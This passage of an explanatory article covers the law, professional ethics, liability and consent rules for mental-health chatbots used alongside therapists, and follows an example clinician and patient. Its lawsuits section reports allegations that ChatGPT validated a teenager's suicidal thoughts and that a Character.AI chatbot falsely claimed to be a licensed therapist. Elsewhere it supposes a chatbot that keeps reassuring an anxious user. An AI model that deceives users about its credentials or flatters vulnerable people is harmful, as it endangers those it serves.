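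Under European Union law, an AI tool that is a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Chatbots sold as treatment could well qualify, while wellness chatbots usually would not. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI, which are now due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, treats mental health software as a medical device if its purpose is medical and its functions go beyond simple tasks such as displaying information. NHS safety standards suit adjunct tools because they require the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys the software each to assess its hazards and name a clinician to oversee that work. "Psychotherapist" and "counsellor" are not legally protected titles in the UK, so there is less of a legal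 basis for a law on the American model, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals.

### What the professions require

The American Psychological Association's ethics code has long allowed psychologists to delegate only work that the other person can do competently with the supervision available. They must also take reasonable steps to see that the person does it competently. This rule was written for human assistants, but it is sensible to ask the same questions about a chatbot's competence and supervision. Under a separate rule on automated test scoring, psychologists remain responsible for how they interpret and apply the results. Ferris is therefore already responsible for what she concludes from a GAD-7 graph that software drew.

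In 2025 the association added guidance on AI in practice, advising psychologists to tell patients when they use AI, check its output for accuracy and make the final decision themselves. *I Don't Trust AI* (Bates, Antor and colleagues, 2026) cites three professional bodies that expect counsellors to disclose AI use, obtain consent, protect clients' data and keep AI from replacing the therapeutic relationship.

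These standards don't require the clinician to be online during every exchange. A psychologist who chose a suitable tool, read a sample of conversations and responded to alerts could meet them and still break Colorado's real-time rule. Colorado's exception may free Ferris from reading Colin's conversations, but she could still breach the standards if she knew the chatbot kept reassuring him and she did nothing. Many licensing boards have adopted the ethics code or something like it, so she could face a complaint to hers.

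### Who may be liable

To win a negligence claim, a patient usually has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused them harm. Who is liable can therefore depend on what went wrong with Colin's chatbot.

- Ferris opens an alert about suicidal thoughts and does nothing. The claim is mainly about her own conduct, although her employer usually answers for it too.
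- The clinic makes her supervise 20 users and gives her no time to read. Colin could argue that the clinic itself was negligent.
- The vendor switches to a model that reassures anxious users, and tells nobody. He could bring a claim over a defective product or under consumer protection law, though courts are still working out when software counts as a product.

Real disputes are likely to combine all three. The vendor may concede that its chatbot gave bad advice but argue that Ferris should have caught it, and that her failure was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the vendor of responsibility for its original fault. If a court agreed, blame could move from the vendor to Ferris, as the nearest human.

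California's AB 2575 would have barred developers of clinical AI, and organisations that deploy it, from arguing that a professional's failure to override an output was a superseding cause. Newsom vetoed it as well. Holland & Knight reports that he objected to an impractical standard of proof and to the labor commissioner's lack of medical expertise. Both objections seem to concern a separate part of the bill that would have protected workers from retaliation, so legislators could reintroduce the liability rule on its own.

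The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom vetoes AI child protection bill amid tech industry opposition* (2025) reports that California's AB 316 prevents AI developers from escaping liability by claiming that their technology acted autonomously. The statute also covers those who modify or use AI, so Ferris's clinic couldn't use that defence either.

Colorado's act includes a clause that protects clinicians from some liability for defects attributable to the tool's developer or deployer. The clause begins "Nothing in this section", so it applies only to the section it appears in, which covers advertising and consumer protection. It does not stop a patient from suing Ferris for malpractice. A clinician in solo practice who chose the chatbot and set it up could also count as its deployer.

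SB 903 would have given employed clinicians firmer protection. The bill would have barred a licensing board from disciplining Ferris for a violation caused solely by a feature she could not control in a tool her employer required. Clinicians who want that protection now have to seek it in their contracts.

The best-known lawsuits concern general chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, have sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. Sewell Setzer III died in 2024, and his mother sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had falsely claimed to be a licensed therapist. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided who was at fault. None of these cases involved a chatbot used as part of a treating clinician's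 care, so they don't show how a court would divide blame for an adjunct tool.

They have influenced legislation, however. California's SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue companion chatbot operators for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) describes SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, which requires operators to assess risks and, in certain cases, notify parents when a child threatens self-harm.

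### What patients must be told, and whether they can refuse

In Colorado, before using AI to record or transcribe a session, a clinician must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and get the client's written consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Consent covers later sessions unless the purpose or manner of use changes materially, and the client can withdraw it at any time. A clinician may not deny therapy because a client refuses or withdraws consent.

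That protects patients from losing care altogether, but perhaps not from pressure to consent. The act doesn't address clinics that give earlier appointments to patients who accept the AI scribe. If refusing means Colin must wait an extra month, he may reluctantly sign a consent form.

The act's consent rule on recording also covers only sessions, so it does not clearly apply to the chatbot's record of what Colin types on Thursday night, which may be more private than anything he says in his Tuesday session. The psychologists' code of ethics partly fills this gap. It requires informed consent to treatment and, where a technique is not yet established, an explanation of its risks, the alternatives and the patient's right to decline. Ferris should therefore offer Colin paper thought records as a real option and treat him no differently if he chooses them.

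Patients may not learn that AI helped write a message. California requires clinics to label messages about a patient's clinical information that were written by generative AI, and to explain how to reach a human. But the label is not required when a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. If Ferris approves a drafted reply to Colin in 40 seconds, Colin gets no label even though nobody has checked the reply carefully.

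Confidentiality depends on who runs the software. A vendor that handles records for Ferris's clinic normally has to follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. When Colin types the same worry into his personal ChatGPT account, HIPAA generally doesn't apply. AB 1979 will narrow this gap in California by extending the state's medical confidentiality duties to businesses that offer consumers a "health care chatbot". Colorado forbids anyone to imply that an AI system keeps users' data as confidential as a therapist would. Even with strong privacy rules, stored conversations can become evidence in a lawsuit, and patients should know this before they start using a chatbot.

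Some patients want to decide for themselves how AI is used in their care. Bates and colleagues collected written answers to open questions from 14 student clients, aged 18 to 23, at one university in the American Midwest. Participants generally accepted AI for scheduling and reminders. They were warier of using it for notes, mainly because of privacy, and nearly all wanted a human to handle crises. One said she would stop seeing a counsellor who used AI in or around her sessions. Another wrote that AI "should NEVER engage with clients". About half were open to AI in counselling if there were good evidence and safeguards for it, and the rest described fear.

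Fourteen students can't represent patients in general. The researchers did not measure how much participants knew about AI, and they couldn't ask follow-up questions because the survey was written. The student who would leave might have felt differently about a tool that only books rooms. Her answer still gives clinicians a reason to raise the subject early, since a patient who finds out later may feel deceived as well as uneasy.

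### How a therapist's access may change what patients write

If Colin knows that Ferris can read his chats, he may not mention that he persuaded a colleague to send the difficult emails for him. Or he may type something he can't bring himself to say aloud, and leave it for her to find.

The student survey did not test this, and the closest evidence is indirect. The experiment in which people were more open with a conversational AI than with a human listener suggests that a human reader could make them more guarded. The prospect of a clinician's call may have had that effect in the Sona study. Most students in the Romanian programme shared few or no chats with their therapists, though they may not have bothered to. None of these studies compared the same chatbot with and without a therapist reading the chats.

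Patients can be more open with a chatbot without their clinician learning more. Suppose 20 of 100 patients would tell a private chatbot that they had started drinking heavily, but only 12 would do so if their therapist could read the chat. The therapist would learn of none of the 20 private disclosures unless patients shared them or the software raised an alert, whereas she would learn of all 12 in the readable chats. But the eight who stayed silent would lose the chance to write about their drinking, and she would have no sign that anything was missing.

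Researchers could measure how a therapist's access to chats affects what patients disclose by randomly assigning patients to two groups. The therapist would read chats by default in one group and only when the patient shared them in the other, with the same crisis alerts in both. Researchers could then compare how often patients mention drinking, abandoned exercises or suicidal thoughts, and how much of this reaches the therapist.

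A clinic can let patients choose whether to keep their chats private, as Grow Therapy does with a private mode that still passes on safety concerns. Ferris should explain that exception before Colin turns the mode on, because a patient who believes a chat is completely private and then gets a call about it may stop writing openly.
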